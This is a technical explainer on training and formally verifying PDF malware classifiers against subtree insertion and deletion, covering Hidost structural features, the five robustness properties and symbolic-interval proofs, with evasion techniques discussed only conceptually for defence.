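# Verifiably robust training of PDF malware classifiers against subtree insertion and deletion

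## PDF structure, Hidost features and why accurate detectors are easy to evade

A PDF malware classifier labels a PDF file malicious or benign. A static classifier does this without opening the file in a PDF reader. It extracts a list of numbers, called features, from the file, and a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples uses them to classify the file. The best static classifiers are right more than 99% of the time on ordinary test files, but they are easy to fool. An attacker can often evade detection by changing other parts of a file while leaving the harmful part intact.

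One response is to train the classifier so that its resistance to evasion can be proved. The designer specifies a class of edits, such as every possible insertion into one branch of the document, and trains a neural network until a checking procedure can prove, for nearly every malicious file, that no edit in the class makes the network classify the file as benign. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) were the first to do this for PDFs, in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. The approach requires that a limited edit to the file produce a limited change in the features, which depends on how a PDF is built and which features the designer picks.

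### Objects, references and the object tree

A PDF file has four parts. The header gives the format version. The body holds the content as a collection of objects. The cross-reference table lists the byte at which each object starts. The trailer, at the end, gives the location of that table and identifies the root object, so PDF readers typically start from the end of the file.

Some objects are simple values, such as numbers, strings and names (identifiers that begin with a slash, like /Type). Others contain further objects. An array is an ordered list, and a dictionary is a set of key-value pairs whose keys are names. A stream is a dictionary followed by raw bytes, which may encode an image, text or a script. An object can have a number, which other objects use to refer to it. For example, "3 0 R" refers to version 0 of object 3.

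A small malicious PDF, modelled on an example from Chen and colleagues, has four numbered objects. Object 1 is the root, a dictionary with three entries. Its /Type entry has the value /Catalog, which marks it as the root. Its /OpenAction entry holds a dictionary that specifies what the PDF reader should do when the user opens the file. In that dictionary, /S gives the kind of action, here JavaScript, and /JS refers to object 2, a stream that contains the exploit script, a /Filter entry (how to decode the bytes) and a /Length entry. The root's /Pages entry refers to object 3, which has a /Type, a /Count of pages and an array, /Kids, that refers to object 4, the only page. Object 4 has a /Parent entry that refers back to object 3.

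That last reference closes a loop, so the objects form a graph and not yet a tree. To get a tree, a program starts at the root, visits everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and never descends a second time into an object it has already visited. Each object keeps only its shortest path from the root. The result is the object tree:

```
/Root
    /Type
    /OpenAction
        /S
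        /JS
            /Filter
            /Length
    /Pages
        /Type
        /Count
        /Kids
            /Type
            /Parent   (refers back to /Pages; the walk stops)
```

A subtree is everything below one direct child of the root, so this file has three: /Type, /OpenAction and /Pages. /Type is a single value, while /Pages contains every page with its fonts and images, so it is far larger in a long document.

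### Hidost: which paths occur in the file

A structural path is the sequence of names from the root to an object, such as /Root/Pages/Count. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, proposed classifying PDFs by their structural paths alone. Earlier static detectors had looked for malicious JavaScript, which attackers can obfuscate and hide almost anywhere in a file. Šrndić and Laskov looked instead for the script's side effects on the document's structure. In their data, paths such as /OpenAction/JS, /Names/JavaScript and /AcroForm/XFA (a type of form that can launch code) pointed towards malware. Paths such as /Metadata, /PageLayout and /Pages/Count pointed towards benign files, partly because malware authors prefer small files and tend to leave out the metadata.

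The shortest-path rule comes from the same work, and its justification is informal. The two researchers assumed that the shortest path to an object is the most meaningful one, and reported that this had always been true in their experience.

They tried representing each path by its number of occurrences, its share of all paths in the file, or whether it occurs. The last gave slightly better detection. A file thus becomes a vector of zeros and ones, with one position for each path on a fixed list. With a list of six paths, the example file becomes the following vector.

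| Structural path on the list | Value for the example file |
| --- | --- |
| /Root/Metadata | 0 |
| /Root/Names/JavaScript | 0 |
| /Root/OpenAction/JS | 1 |
| /Root/OpenAction/S | 1 |
| /Root/Pages/Count | 1 |
| /Root/Type | 1 |

The corpus of 658,763 PDFs contained over 9 million distinct paths, largely because the format lets authors invent names for fonts and other things. Two-thirds of the paths occurred in only one file, according to *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files* (Šrndić, 2017), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work. Keeping only paths found in at least 1,000 files cut the number of paths to 6,087. The selection deliberately ignored whether those files were malicious or benign, because a list of paths typical of one class would have made it easy for attackers to see what to add.

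The name Hidost came later, in Šrndić and Laskov's *Hidost* (2016). That version also handled Flash files, merged paths that differ only in an arbitrary name or a repeated step, and recorded numerical values where present. In work on robustness, "Hidost features" mostly means the binary features from 2013, and Chen and colleagues used the term this way too. They ran the Hidost extractor, with its default path compaction, on training files from Contagio, a public malware archive. This produced 3,514 distinct paths, each with its own position in the feature vector.

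A path that is not on the list has no position in the vector. Adding content at such a path doesn't change the features, so it can't help disguise a malicious file. But moving a script to such a path removes it from the features. Šrndić calls this way of hiding scripts the primary security vulnerability of the 2013 design, and the 2016 merging rules fix much of it but not all.

### PDFrate, and why its features suit proofs badly

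*Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) introduced PDFrate, the other detector that researchers attack most often. PDFrate uses 202 features, including the number of characters in the author field, the number of times the keyword "endobj" appears, the total number of pixels in all images, and the number of JavaScript markers. A random forest (many decision trees that vote) uses these to classify each file. Chen and colleagues report that PDFrate is 99% accurate on Contagio and wrongly flags 0.2% of benign files.

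Suppose an attacker inserts pages from a harmless report into the example file. This increases many of PDFrate's features, including the page count, object count and pixel total. The page count alone can rise to the largest integer the program can store. One could still bound each feature between its current value and that maximum, but the range would be so wide that a proof about the network's output over all of it would be very unlikely to succeed.

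In Hidost's terms, the same insertion can change only features under /Root/Pages, and only from 0 to 1. In the data of Chen and colleagues, there are at most 1,195 such features. The other 2,319 keep their values however many pages the attacker adds. This allows up to 2^1195 possible vectors, too many to test one at a time, but they can all be described briefly by letting each feature under /Root/Pages lie between its present value and 1 and fixing the rest. A proof procedure can start from such a description, which is why Chen and colleagues built on Hidost features.

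A disadvantage of Hidost is that it needs a parser, a program that reconstructs the PDF's objects and their references, whereas PDFrate matches text patterns in the raw file. Malicious PDFs are often malformed, sometimes on purpose, and still work in the victim's reader. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which every parser failed on hundreds of malicious samples. Chen and colleagues lost few files this way, parsing 6,867 of 6,896 malicious training files and 3,416 of 3,448 malicious test files. Still, a proof about Hidost features does not cover files that the parser cannot open.

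### What high accuracy leaves out

The better version of the 2013 detector was a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. It caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of 90,834 benign ones, an accuracy of 99.96%, but the training and test files came from the same shuffled collection.

When Šrndić and Laskov retrained the detector weekly and tested it on each new week's files for ten weeks, it caught 87.14% of the malware, against 92.81% for the best antivirus product. Much of the shortfall came from one week, when the detector misclassified a batch of 1,842 malicious files. The files differed in their bytes but had identical structure, so the classifier treated them as a single data point, which fell just on the benign side of the decision boundary. A similar batch had the same 99 paths plus 11 more and fell well inside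 the malicious side. Eleven binary features therefore determined how thousands of files were classified, and there is no sign that anyone had targeted this detector.

The thesis remarks that the detector was not in commercial use, so malware authors could safely ignore it. Test accuracy is poor evidence of security because it measures how the classifier does on files made by people who were not trying to evade it. An attacker's next file will come from a different distribution, because the attacker will choose one that the classifier gets wrong.

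Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, explain why such files usually exist. Malicious training files differ from benign ones in many ways unrelated to the harm they do, and a model trained to minimise errors will use those differences if they help. For example, missing metadata is a good sign of malware in the test set, but an attacker can easily add metadata. Chen and colleagues mention an even cruder method, in which padding a malicious PDF to 7,050,000 bytes got it past Gmail's scanner.

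Šrndić and Laskov simulated an attack by copying every feature of the most confidently benign file into 5,000 malicious feature vectors. They called this the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". A linear model's accuracy fell to about 50%, but their preferred non-linear model missed only 30 files, up from 28. This result rests on an assumption, which they stated openly but could not verify, that attackers can only add content because removing things might break the exploit. The assumption was wrong. Xu and colleagues used an automated search that also deleted and replaced objects, and it evaded the detector with working versions of all 500 malicious files they tried. Many deletions don't break the exploit. In the example file, plenty of PDF readers will decode the script's stream without a correct /Length entry.

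Malicious PDFs also carry a wider range of attacks than they once did. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov wrote that the vast majority of PDF exploits relied on JavaScript. In 2025 Liu and colleagues described PDFs as the most common malicious attachment in phishing campaigns. They added that web browsers now have built-in PDF readers, which lets attackers use a PDF to exploit flaws in browsers and web applications. A phishing PDF may need no exploit, only a page that looks like an invoice and a link to a fake login site. In the object tree, that link is an ordinary path under /Root/Pages, like the link in any honest document. A binary feature records that the link exists but not where it leads. Detectors that read structure are therefore best suited to attacks that produce distinctive structure, like the script under /OpenAction. A proof that edits cannot hide a malicious file does not help when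 the classifier labels the unedited file benign.

### Bounded attackers, unbounded attackers and three rates

An alternative to measuring accuracy is to specify which edits an attacker may make and count how many malicious PDFs are still detected. A robustness property requires that no edit within a stated limit changes a malicious PDF's verdict to benign. For example, the limit might allow an attacker to insert anything, but only into one subtree.

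A bounded attacker makes only edits that the property covers, but may know the network's weights, its training data and the defence itself, and may have unlimited time. An unbounded attacker may make any edit. Real attackers are unbounded. The approach rules out simple edits in the hope that evasion will then take more steps and more effort.

Three rates recur in the evidence.

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files wrongly called malicious.
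- Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of malicious test files for which a proof shows that no edit within a given property evades detection.
- Estimated robust accuracy (ERA) is the share of malicious test files still detected after someone has tried a particular attack on them.

The FPR should be reported with the other two metrics because a program that calls every PDF malicious has a VRA of 100% for every property but is useless. Small differences in FPR also matter, since benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones in most places where a detector would run. A mail server that handles 100,000 benign PDFs a day would block 1,000 of them at an FPR of 1%, and about 11 at the 0.011% that Šrndić and Laskov measured.

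Unlike VRA, ERA depends on the attack used to measure it, so a high ERA may only mean that the attack was weak. For the same classifier, test files and property, VRA cannot exceed the ERA measured with an attack that makes only edits the property allows. If a file counts towards VRA, no allowed edit evades detection, so the attack must fail on that file and the file counts towards ERA too.

Suppose the procedure finds proofs for 900 of 1,000 malicious test files, a VRA of 90%. An attack limited to the edits the property allows then evades detection with 30 of the other 100, which gives an ERA of 97%. The true share of files that no allowed edit can disguise is between 90% and 97%. Some of the 70 undecided files may be safe even though the proof method, which relies on approximations, can't prove it, and a stronger attack may be able to disguise others.

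The inequality no longer holds if the attacker makes edits that the property doesn't cover. A classifier can have a VRA of 99% for insertions into one subtree and an ERA of zero against an attacker who edits two, so a VRA figure is hard to interpret without knowing which edits its property allows.

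## Subtree distance and the five robustness properties

A limit on the attacker's edits has to make sense for the file and translate into limits on the classifier's features. Chen and colleagues limit the number of branches of the object tree that the attacker can change. Pasting a thousand-page report into a malicious PDF changes one branch, /Root/Pages, and so does deleting a single number from that branch.

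### Counting changed subtrees

Let S be the set of subtrees under the root of the original malicious file, and S′ the set under the root of the edited file. The subtree distance between the two files is the size of

(S ∪ S′) − (S ∩ S′)

which is the number of subtrees that occur in only one of the two files.

Read literally, this formula counts some edits twice. Suppose the attacker deletes the /Length entry of the exploit script in the four-object example file. S contains /Type, /Pages and the old /OpenAction, while S′ contains /Type, /Pages and the new /OpenAction. The formula excludes the shared subtrees but counts the old and new versions of /OpenAction separately because they differ, so the distance is two. Adding a /Metadata subtree to a file that had none gives a distance of one.

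In the slides for their conference talk, however, Chen and colleagues give this same deletion of /Length as an example of distance one, which they describe as "arbitrary changes in 1 out of N subtrees under root". So the distance is the number of names directly under the root whose contents differ between the two files.

Subtree distance is a form of Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two words of equal length differ. The feature set has 42 subtrees, so a PDF is like a word of 42 letters in which each letter is the entire content of one subtree, possibly empty. A change to one subtree adds one to the distance, however large the change is. One malicious PDF in the slides got past Gmail's classifier after 12,188 objects were inserted under /Root/Pages, and the edited file was still at distance one from the original.

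### Why not count changed features?

Research on image classifiers usually limits an attacker in terms of features, such as how many pixels may change or by how much. This works because an image's features are its pixels. A PDF attacker edits objects, and the number of features an edit changes depends heavily on its location. In Chen and colleagues' data, changing /Root/Metadata flips at most 4 features, while changing /Root/Pages can flip up to 1,195.

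The L0 distance is the number of features that differ. A limit of 4 covers any change to the metadata but excludes most insertions of ordinary pages, because these add fonts, images and text with their own paths.

Raising the limit to 1,195 covers every insertion of pages, but it also covers many other changes. If a malicious file has 100 of the listed paths, an attacker could remove all 100 and add the paths of any benign document that has up to 1,095 of them. The file would then have the same feature vector as the benign document, and the property would require the classifier to classify it as malicious. No useful classifier could satisfy the property for many malicious files.

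A subtree distance of one also permits 1,195 changed features, but only if they are all under /Root/Pages, so the features for the script under /Root/OpenAction remain in the classifier's input.

### From properties to boxes

Earlier attacks on PDF classifiers consist mostly of insertions, deletions and replacements, and a replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion. The researchers therefore defined separate properties for insertion and deletion. *Certified Robustness Properties for Security Classifiers*, a poster on the same work by Chen, Wang and colleagues, states both properties for a general distance k, requiring the classifier to withstand any insertion, or any deletion, in any k subtrees. The five properties are special cases of these two general ones.

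| Property | Edits that must not turn a malicious verdict into a benign one |
| --- | --- |
| A | Deleting anything within any one subtree |
| B | Inserting anything within any one subtree |
| C | Deleting anything within any two subtrees |
| D | Inserting anything within any 41 subtrees, which is all but one |
| E | Inserting anything within all 42 subtrees |

Deleting "within" a subtree can mean removing part or all of it. If /Metadata has two children, /Length and /Type, under property A the attacker can remove either child, both children or the whole of /Metadata.

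To check a property, the researchers translate it into boxes, which are sets of feature vectors defined by a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Insertion can only add paths, so features in the chosen subtree may change only from 0 to 1. Deletion can only remove paths, so they may change only from 1 to 0. Outside the chosen subtrees, both limits equal the feature's current value.

The table covers the six paths listed earlier and a seventh that the example file lacks, /Root/Pages/Annots/Type. This path records the type of an annotation on a page, such as a link. The table gives the file's own features and one box for each property. An entry of "0 to 1" means that the feature may vary.

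| Path | File | A: /OpenAction | B: /Pages | C: /OpenAction and /Pages | D: all but /Names | E: all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| /Root/Metadata | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| /Root/Names/JavaScript | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| /Root/OpenAction/JS | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| /Root/OpenAction/S | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| /Root/Pages/Annots/Type | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
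| /Root/Pages/Count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| /Root/Type | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most properties need several boxes per file, because the attacker chooses where to edit. This short list covers five subtrees, and the file has three of them. Property A needs three boxes, one for each subtree the attacker can delete from. Property C also needs three, one for each pair of those subtrees, which matches the number in the poster for its version of this file. Property B needs five, one for each subtree on the list, including the two the file lacks. Property D also needs five, one for each subtree the attacker might leave alone. Property E needs only one, because the attacker has no choice of subtree.

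The file satisfies a property only if the model classifies every vector in each of these boxes as malicious.

The real list has 3,514 paths, which makes the boxes enormous. The /OpenAction subtree has 560 of these paths, /Pages has 1,195, and the other 40 subtrees share the remaining 1,759. If a malicious file already has five of the paths under /Pages, its property B box for that subtree has 1,190 features free to vary and contains 2^1190 binary vectors. If the file has 100 listed paths in all, its property E box has 3,414 free features.

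### Checking the published counts

Chen and colleagues generated boxes for the 6,867 malicious training files and 3,416 malicious test files that they could parse. Their counts agree with the rules above.

| Property | Boxes per file | Training boxes | Test boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One for each subtree in the file | 30,818 | 15,752 |
| B | 42 | 288,414 | 143,472 |
| C | One for each pair of subtrees in the file | 63,251 | 34,136 |
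| D | 42 | 288,414 | 143,472 |
| E | 1 | 6,867 | 3,416 |

For property B, 6,867 × 42 = 288,414 and 3,416 × 42 = 143,472. Property D has the same totals because choosing 41 subtrees out of 42 amounts to choosing the one to leave out. (The paper sometimes gives the number of test files as 3,461, but only 3,416 fits these totals, so two digits have probably changed places.)

Property A averages about 4.5 boxes per training file and 4.6 per test file, so a typical malicious PDF in this collection has only four or five of the 42 subtrees. This fits the earlier observation that malware authors keep their files small.

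Property C has one box for each pair of subtrees. A file with n subtrees has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four subtrees give 6 boxes and five give 10. The training average is 9.2, more than the 7.9 that the formula gives for n = 4.5, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of subtrees and larger files therefore raise the average. The two averages are consistent if the number of subtrees per training file has a standard deviation of about 1.7.

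### Which properties imply which

An attacker who may delete from two subtrees can choose to delete from only one, so property C covers every edit that property A covers. A classifier that satisfies C for a file therefore also satisfies A. In the example table, the property A box for /OpenAction lies inside the property C box for /OpenAction and /Pages, because every feature can vary at least as much in the second box.

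Insertion works the same way. The property B box for /Pages lies inside every property D box that leaves out a subtree other than /Pages, and all the property D boxes lie inside the single property E box. So a proof of E for a file also proves D and B for it. This holds even if a separate attempt to prove B fails, which can happen when the proof method uses approximations.

The implications don't run the other way.

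The insertion and deletion properties don't imply each other, because for any file, the insertion boxes and the deletion boxes share only one vector, the file's own. Property E requires that no insertion, however large, can make the classifier miss a malicious file. Monotonic classifiers, whose malice score cannot fall when a feature value increases, satisfy E by design for any file they already detect, but E doesn't protect against deletions.

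### What the boxes include beyond real attacks

Many vectors in these boxes don't correspond to a working attack. Under Property A, the attacker can delete /OpenAction/JS, which removes the exploit. The attacker can also delete the script's /Filter entry, without which the PDF reader can't decode the script. Deleting all of /Pages leaves a document with no pages, which some PDF readers may refuse to open.

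Some vectors don't correspond to any PDF. Hidost records a path for an object and for the objects inside it, so a real file that has /OpenAction/JS/Filter also has /OpenAction/JS. The limits in a box apply to each feature separately, so a box can contain a vector with the inner path but not the outer one. Boxes also contain fractional values such as 0.5, although real features are always 0 or 1.

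A proof is still sound when the box includes harmless files, because a classifier that labels everything in the box malicious also labels the real attacks in it malicious. Including the harmless files also avoids the work of deciding which of 2^1190 edited files would still run their exploit. Chen and colleagues accept these files as long as training on the box does not raise the false positive rate for benign PDFs.

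That condition is hard to meet in full. Deleting the whole /OpenAction subtree from the example file leaves a plain one-page document. On the seven-path list, its vector is identical to that of a benign one-page document with no script or metadata. Property A requires the classifier to classify this vector as malicious, so it must also flag the benign document. Most benign PDFs contain more than this, which limits the number of such collisions.

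Property E creates a different conflict. Its box contains every vector that has all of the malicious file's listed paths, whatever else it has. A long, benign form that runs a script when it opens may well have all the paths of a small malicious file. Letting the attacker edit more subtrees is likely to put more benign documents inside a box, which is the reason given in the poster for keeping the distance small.

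A designer could instead hold fixed the features that would compromise the malicious function if changed on their own. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) call these features conserved in *Improving robustness of ML classifiers against realizable evasion attacks using conserved features*. They first tested the common approach of making a detector robust to changes in its features, whether or not a working attack could make those changes. For PDF detectors that use structure, this had limited effectiveness against attacks that modified actual malware. Adding conserved features to the model significantly improved the results.

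The deletion boxes don't use this idea, since they let every feature in the chosen subtree fall to 0, including the ones that record the exploit. This makes property A stricter than necessary, but it also means the property doesn't depend on correctly identifying what an exploit requires. Malware authors might find an exploit that requires something else.

### What the boxes leave out

The most obvious omission is an edit that touches more subtrees than the property allows, however small the change in each.

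Combinations of insertion and deletion are easier to overlook, because they can fall outside the boxes even at distance one. Suppose the attacker deletes /Count from /Pages in the example file and adds an annotation in the same subtree, which lowers one feature and raises another. The property A box for /Pages only allows features to decrease, and the property B box only allows them to increase, so the new vector is in neither. It is also outside every box for C, D and E. To cover every change to one subtree, a property would need boxes in which all of that subtree's features can vary between 0 and 1, and none of the five has such boxes.

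Chen and colleagues say they don't write a separate property for replacement because it combines deletion and insertion. This justifies calling insertion and deletion building blocks, but a classifier that withstands each of them alone may still fail when an attacker combines them. Suppose a classifier gives a file a score of 3 and calls anything above 0 malicious. A certain deletion lowers the score by 2, and so does a certain insertion. Either edit alone leaves a score of 1, so the file is still classified as malicious, but both together lower the score to −1, and the classifier calls the file benign.

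The same problem arises when an attacker moves content between subtrees. In one move the researchers tried, the exploit goes from /Root/OpenAction/JS to /Root/Pages/Kids/AA, an entry that can trigger a script from a page. In the features, this is a deletion in one subtree and an insertion in another. The paper describes the move as "covered by the insertion and deletion properties" for Robust A+B, the network trained to satisfy both A and B. The two properties cover each half of the move separately, but the whole move is at subtree distance two and lies outside every box for both properties. The move may well fail against this network in practice, but A and B don't guarantee it.

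When an attacker moves the exploit to a path that is not on the list, the hiding place that worried Šrndić, only the removal of the old paths changes the classifier's input vector. If those paths were all in one subtree, the resulting vector lies in a property A box, so a proof of A covers the move even though the attacker changed two places in the file.

Each of the five properties defines a box around the features of a malicious file. They give no guarantee about reverse mimicry, in which the attacker injects an exploit into a benign PDF. The resulting file might fall inside the property E box of a known malicious file, if it contains all of that file's listed paths, but nothing ensures this.

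Each proof also concerns only one malicious file. When a new PDF arrives at a mail server, the defender doesn't know which file it was edited from, if any, so can't look up whether a proof covers it. The proofs for 3,416 test files are evidence of how often the classifier would still detect similar malware after the same edits.

### Does an edit to the file stay inside its box?

The attacker edits a file, but the proof is about feature vectors, so it applies only if every permitted edit produces a vector inside one of the boxes. This condition can fail because of the parser or the shortest-path rule.

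The researchers' parser, a modified version of pdfrw, failed on 29 training files and 32 test files, so the VRA figures exclude them. If the VRA is 99% over the 3,416 parsed test files, counting the other 32 as failures would lower it to 98.1%. A less visible risk is that different programs may reconstruct different trees from an edited file. The Hidost extractor uses another parser, Poppler, and the victim opens the file in a third program. If their trees differ, the features may not describe the document the victim opens.

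The shortest-path rule raises a harder problem, because a new reference in one subtree can change the features of another. Suppose the attacker adds a /Metadata entry to the root of the example file and makes it refer to object 2, the exploit script, but changes nothing under /OpenAction.

The Hidost extractor works level by level, so it now reaches the script through /Root/Metadata, one step from the root, before it reaches /Root/OpenAction/JS, two steps away. As Šrndić and Laskov describe the procedure, it treats the repeated reference at /Root/OpenAction/JS as an end point. The script's /Filter and /Length entries now appear under /Root/Metadata. The path /Root/OpenAction/JS remains, but /Root/OpenAction/JS/Filter and /Root/OpenAction/JS/Length disappear, and if they are on the list, their features fall from 1 to 0.

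This vector lies outside the property B box for /Metadata, because that box holds everything under /OpenAction fixed. It also lies outside the boxes for D and E, because no insertion box allows a feature to change from 1 to 0. A PDF reader that ignores faulty metadata would presumably still run the script.

Shared objects already affect the features of ordinary files. Šrndić and Laskov found that /OpenAction/Contents and /OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet are among the paths most typical of benign PDFs. /Contents and /Resources are normally entries of a page. They appear under /OpenAction because many benign documents are set to open at a particular page, and the path to that page through /OpenAction is at least as short as the one through /Pages. This probably also explains why /OpenAction has as many as 560 features under it.

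Whether the added /Metadata reference contradicts property B depends on what counts as a subtree. If S and S′ come from the object tree, with each object at its shortest path, the edit changes both /Metadata and /OpenAction, so its distance is two and property B does not cover it. The guarantee still holds, but it excludes an edit that the attacker makes in only one place. If a subtree is instead the part of the file that the attacker edits, the distance is one and the boxes for B are too small.

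Which meaning applies is unclear from the published descriptions. Chen and colleagues say that an insertion raises features only in the chosen subtree, but they don't say how they treat an inserted reference to an existing object. It is also unclear whether such references would help an attacker evade detection, since they remove some signs of a script but add unusual paths elsewhere. The researchers' standard example, pasting in pages from a benign document, mostly avoids the problem because those pages come with their own fonts, images and text and refer to those rather than to the exploit.

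## How symbolic intervals prove that no allowed edit changes the verdict

A proof computes a lower bound on the network's score over the whole box, which avoids testing the vectors one at a time. If the bound is positive, the network classifies every vector in the box as malicious.

Chen and colleagues took their method from two earlier verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal and the idea of carrying algebraic expressions through a network. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, which handles the network's non-linear steps more precisely than ReluVal.

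### The score and why it is hard to bound

The PDF networks have 3,514 inputs, one for each structural path, followed by two hidden layers of 200 neurons and two outputs, one for each class. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant called the bias. In the hidden layers, it then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone:

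ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A final step called softmax turns the two outputs into probabilities without changing which is larger, so a proof about the verdict can ignore it. The verdict is malicious exactly when the score s, the malicious output minus the benign output, is positive.

Without the ReLUs, s would be a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Its minimum over a box would be easy to find, with positively weighted features at their lower limits and negatively weighted ones at their upper limits. The ReLUs make s piecewise linear, and its formula changes when one of them switches on or off. The 400 ReLUs have 2^400 possible on/off combinations. Many never occur for a given box, but there are generally still too many to check.

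The verifiers therefore settle for an approximation that errs in only one direction. Chen and colleagues call an analysis sound if the range it computes for a box contains every output that the network produces on that box:

{f(x) : x in the box} ⊆ computed range

Suppose the computed range for s is [0.25, 3]. All the true scores lie in that range, so they are positive and the box is safe. If the computed range is [−0.1, 3], the analysis does not prove that the box is safe. Some vector in the box may have a negative score, or the computed range may be wider than the true range.

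### Plain intervals

The simplest sound analysis replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. Multiplying [a, b] by a positive weight w gives [wa, wb], and a negative weight swaps the ends, giving [wb, wa]. A ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

The ReluVal paper proves in two steps that the interval calculation is sound. First, if every interval has zero width, the calculation gives the network's exact output. Second, widening the input intervals produces an output interval that contains the old one, a property called inclusion isotonicity. Every vector in a box is itself a box of zero width, so its exact output lies within the range computed for the whole box.

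A network with three features and three hidden neurons shows what goes wrong. Let x1 record a script under /Root/OpenAction, and let x2 and x3 record two paths under /Root/Pages that the malicious file lacks. The attacker may insert anything under /Root/Pages, so x1 = 1 while x2 and x3 range over [0, 1]. The network computes

```
h1 = ReLU(2*x1 + x2 - x3)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - x3)
h3 = ReLU(x2 + x3 - 1)
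s  = h1 - h2 - 0.75*h3
```

This box has only four binary vectors, so their scores are easy to check by hand.

| x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h3 | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Every score is positive, so no insertion evades this network. Plain intervals can't prove this because the score range they produce includes negative values. They give h1 the range [1, 3], h2 the range [0, 2] and h3 the range [0, 1], so the computed score ranges from 1 − 2 − 0.75 = −1.75 to 3 − 0 − 0 = 3.

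The value −1.75 is impossible because it requires h1 = 1 and h2 = 2 at the same time, and h1 is 1 only when x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, while h2 is 2 only when x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. Plain intervals record the range of each neuron but not how the neurons vary together. Wang and colleagues call this the dependency problem. Their smallest example is 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. This equals x, so it lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and gets [−1, 2].

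A PDF network has far more room for this error, since all 200 neurons in its first layer read the same 3,514 features.

### Carrying expressions instead of numbers

ReluVal delays computing numeric bounds. For each neuron, it keeps an expression in terms of the original features so that shared terms can cancel later.

In the example, h1 receives 2x1 + x2 − x3. The smallest value of this expression in the box is 1, so the ReLU never changes it, and h1 equals the expression everywhere in the box. The expression for h2, x1 + x2 − x3, has a minimum of 0, so the ReLU leaves it alone too. Subtracting gives

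h1 − h2 = (2x1 + x2 − x3) − (x1 + x2 − x3) = x1 = 1

The two features that the attacker controls no longer appear in this part of the score, which leaves s = 1 − 0.75·h3. Since h3 is at most 1, s is at least 0.25, which proves the box safe. The bound is tight because the vector with x2 = x3 = 1 has a score of exactly 0.25.

A larger network needs two expressions for each neuron, a lower one that its value never falls below and an upper one that it never exceeds. The two are identical in the first layer before the ReLUs, where the weighted sum is exact, but they can differ after that. To build the lower expression for a neuron in the next layer, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the lower expression of its input neuron and each negative weight by the upper expression, then adds up the products and the bias. It swaps the lower and upper expressions to build the neuron's upper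 expression. Finally, the verifier finds the minimum of the score's lower expression over the box, which is easy because the expression is linear.

Symbolic intervals work well for boxes that come from PDF edits. The features that the attacker can't change are constants, so they merge into the bias. If a file already has five of the 1,195 paths under /Root/Pages, the insertion box for that subtree gives expressions with at most 1,190 variable terms. One pass through the network handles all these terms together, and the amount of computation depends on the number of features and neurons, not on the 2^1190 binary vectors in the box.

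### When a ReLU can go either way

A ReLU leaves an expression unchanged if the expression is never negative in the box, and always outputs 0 if it is never positive. If the expression's value z runs from a number l below 0 to a number u above 0, the output is 0 in part of the box and z in the rest, so no single linear expression equals the output everywhere in the box. In the example this happens to h3, whose input x2 + x3 − 1 runs from −1 to 1.

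For such a neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0, and replaces the upper expression with its largest value unless that expression is positive throughout the box. Wang and colleagues call this concretisation. It is sound, but later layers can no longer cancel the input terms that a replaced expression shared with those of other neurons.

Neurify keeps a linear expression on both sides. It places the ReLU between two lines:

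lower line: u·z / (u − l)

upper line: u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Because the slope is between 0 and 1, the lower line never rises above the ReLU's output, which is z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

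The lines are parallel, and the vertical distance between them, −ul/(u − l), is also the largest error of either line. Concretisation can be wrong by as much as u. For a ReLU whose input runs from −1 to 1, using the relaxation instead of concretisation reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5. If the input runs from −0.1 to 1, so that the ReLU is almost always on, the largest error falls from 1 to about 0.09. But if the input runs from −1 to 0.1, it falls only from 0.1 to about 0.09. The relaxation therefore helps most with neurons that are almost always on, whose expressions are also the most worth keeping.

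In the second layer, where a neuron's lower and upper expressions may differ, Neurify applies the lower line to the lower expression and the upper line to the upper one. Each line uses the l and u of its own expression.

For h3, l = −1 and u = 1. The upper line gives h3 ≤ (x2 + x3)/2, and therefore

s ≥ 1 − 0.375·x2 − 0.375·x3

The minimum is again 0.25, at x2 = x3 = 1. On this tiny network the relaxation gives no tighter a bound than concretisation, because h3 goes straight into the score and has nothing to cancel with. On larger networks it tightens the bounds considerably. Wang and colleagues measured the output ranges of a digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons, for 100 images and five perturbation sizes. The average width was 1,271 with the older interval method and 624 with the relaxation.

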